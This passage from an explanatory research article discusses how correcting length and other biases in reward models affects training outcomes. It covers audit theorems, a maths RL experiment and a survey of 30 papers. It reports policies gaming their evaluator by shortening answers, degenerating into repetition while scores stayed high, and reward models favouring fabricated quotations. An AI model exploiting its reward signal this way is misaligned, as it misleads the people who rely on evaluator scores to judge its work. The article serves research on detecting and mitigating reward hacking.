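In model D's answers, for instance, longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length also improved quality, and the correction stops that. All four developers get the same audit results because they use the same audit answers, scores and quality labels. Adding more audit answers or measuring more features in them wouldn't help predict the outcome of training, which depends on correlations in the starting model's answers.

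The theorem therefore requires the audit answers to come from somewhere other than the starting model. If they come from that model, and β is known, a developer can estimate the result of training by importance weighting, which weights each answer by e^(score / β). This fails when the trained model favours answers that were rare at the start, because a few answers then carry most of the weight. In the first example, the one confident answer would carry 80% of the weight, and the 100 answers would have an effective sample size of less than two.

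The theorem proves that an audit can mislead, but not how often this happens. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers trained models with ten different reward models and compared the results with the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Audit scores are therefore useful for ruling out poor evaluators, but an evaluator with a good score can easily still produce a bad result.

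### What evidence is enough

A second theorem states that a developer can identify the outcome by also examining the policy-induced distributions. The developer trains one model on the uncorrected score and another on the corrected score, then measures true quality and the other biasing features in both models' answers. The proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes.

The measurements are difficult to make. Measuring true quality requires human judgments, answers that software can check, or a judge that doesn't share the evaluator's biases. The developer also has to choose which other features to measure, and the results cover only those features. For a length correction, the paper suggests tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy during best-of-N selection or a short training run. It recommends repeating the test with a second starting model because the outcome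 can depend on which one is used.

### When the corrected score becomes the reward

Li and colleagues tested how the strength of a correction affects training. In September 2026 they used their evaluator of maths solutions, which gives lower scores to longer answers, as the only reward for a 4-billion-parameter model. In an early run with uncorrected scores, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and the evaluator's average score rose to 0.70 above the share of answers that were correct.

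They then trained four models with different amounts of length correction. They measured the correction's strength by comparing how much it varied among eight answers to the same question with the score gap between correct and incorrect answers. They measured accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems that each model attempted eight times. The starting model scored 21.2%.

| Correction strength | Change in response length | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
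|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

Stronger corrections produced longer answers. Without correction, the model exploited the evaluator's preference for short answers, and with the strongest correction it wrote longer ones. A correction of about 20% might have kept length steady, but the 16% run came close to that and finished less than a point above the starting model. The exact relationship is uncertain because there was only one run at each strength, and the runs lasted between 87 and 257 steps.

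The most strongly corrected model briefly did better than a model trained on verified answers, which peaked at 25.0%, but then began repeating itself. The average number of times a response stated its answer rose from 1.8 to 68, and the share of responses that never finished their reasoning rose from 25% to 91%. Across checkpoints, these repetitions tracked the loss of accuracy much more closely than response length did. The correction did not include repetition. Comparing the evaluator's average score with the true share of correct answers did not reveal the problem, because the two stayed close throughout.

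Converting the corrected score into a pass or fail stopped the drift. An answer received a reward of 1 if its corrected score exceeded 0.52 and 0 otherwise, so raising the score of a passing answer further did not increase the reward. In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value. The length correction was still necessary. With a similar threshold but no correction, responses shortened by 20% in 100 steps and accuracy fell by four points.

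Models trained with pass/fail rewards also lost most of what they had gained. On AIME 2026, the three runs peaked at an average of 25.7% and finished at 21.2%, where they had started. On a broader set of four benchmarks, one of these models scored 41.1% after 300 steps, compared with 40.0% for the starting model and 41.8% for the one trained on verified answers. The evaluator also became more lenient in practice. At first, its pass rate exceeded the share of correct answers by up to one percentage point, and by step 300 the excess was about five points.

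These results cover one small model and one subject. A pass/fail threshold suits maths because answers are right or wrong, but it would discard more information about essays or advice, where most answers fall somewhere in between.

### Does retraining avoid the problem?

Retraining can avoid some of the errors that come from subtracting a pooled curve. Training an evaluator to ignore length when comparing answers to the same prompt targets the preference that best-of-N selection acts on. The re-test offers some support for this, since the four newer reward models had smaller within-prompt correlations than the older DeBERTa before any further correction. Their developers had used data meant to remove length bias, but the models also differ from DeBERTa in size and design, so the training data may not be the only reason.

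But the first theorem still applies to a retrained evaluator. In the example with four starting models, subtracting length from the score and retraining the evaluator to ignore length both leave a score of confidence plus quality, and the result still depends on the starting model.

A retrained evaluator can also have other biases that optimization can exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an independent audit of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer reward models. The audit changed one attribute at a time while holding length constant, and found ten attributes that the reward model favoured and a strong LLM judge disfavoured. They included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and made-up quotations from named officials. The audit did not train a model on these scores, so it doesn't show which of the ten a policy would learn.

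Corrections built into training can also weaken as the model changes. With DPO, for example, researchers can calculate the reward that the training implies. In experiments the paper cites, this implied reward correlated only weakly with length on the original preference data but substantially on the trained model's own answers. Adding a length penalty to the training objective made answers shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implied reward in 11 of 12 settings.

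Data intervention has failed at this stage too. Bu and colleagues trained one language model with an ordinary reward model and another with a length-balanced reward model, and GPT-4o preferred the one trained with the ordinary reward model.

### What published papers measured

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning, including methods that change the training data. Five show true quality falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of them comes from the best-of-N re-test. Of the other 25, 12 report that models trained or selected with the correction produced better outputs, and 13 did not measure the quality of those outputs. None reported the changes in other biasing features needed to confirm that the mitigation succeeded, and none measured confidence in the trained model's answers.

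The survey introduced this demanding standard, and its own re-test doesn't meet it either. The re-test measured length and quality but no other biasing feature, so it can't confirm that the projection succeeded on the four reward models where it raised the win rate.

For data interventions, a gain after training is still better evidence than higher accuracy on RewardBench, because the improvement has survived some optimization. But the gain doesn't show that the evaluator stopped relying on the biasing feature, or that no other bias grew. Liu and colleagues' best-of-N test, for example, covered only the phrase they had planted. An LLM judge used to measure the gain may share the evaluator's preferences, so a policy that became more confident and less accurate could appear to have improved.

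Human judgments avoid the last problem, and they can reveal improvements that an audit misses. In one experiment the survey cites, retraining a reward model on contrasting instructions changed its accuracy on preference tests by no more than one point. Yet people found a language model's answers more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%, when it was trained with the retrained reward model. The experiment was a single run and didn't measure whether the answers had also become longer, more confident or more flattering.
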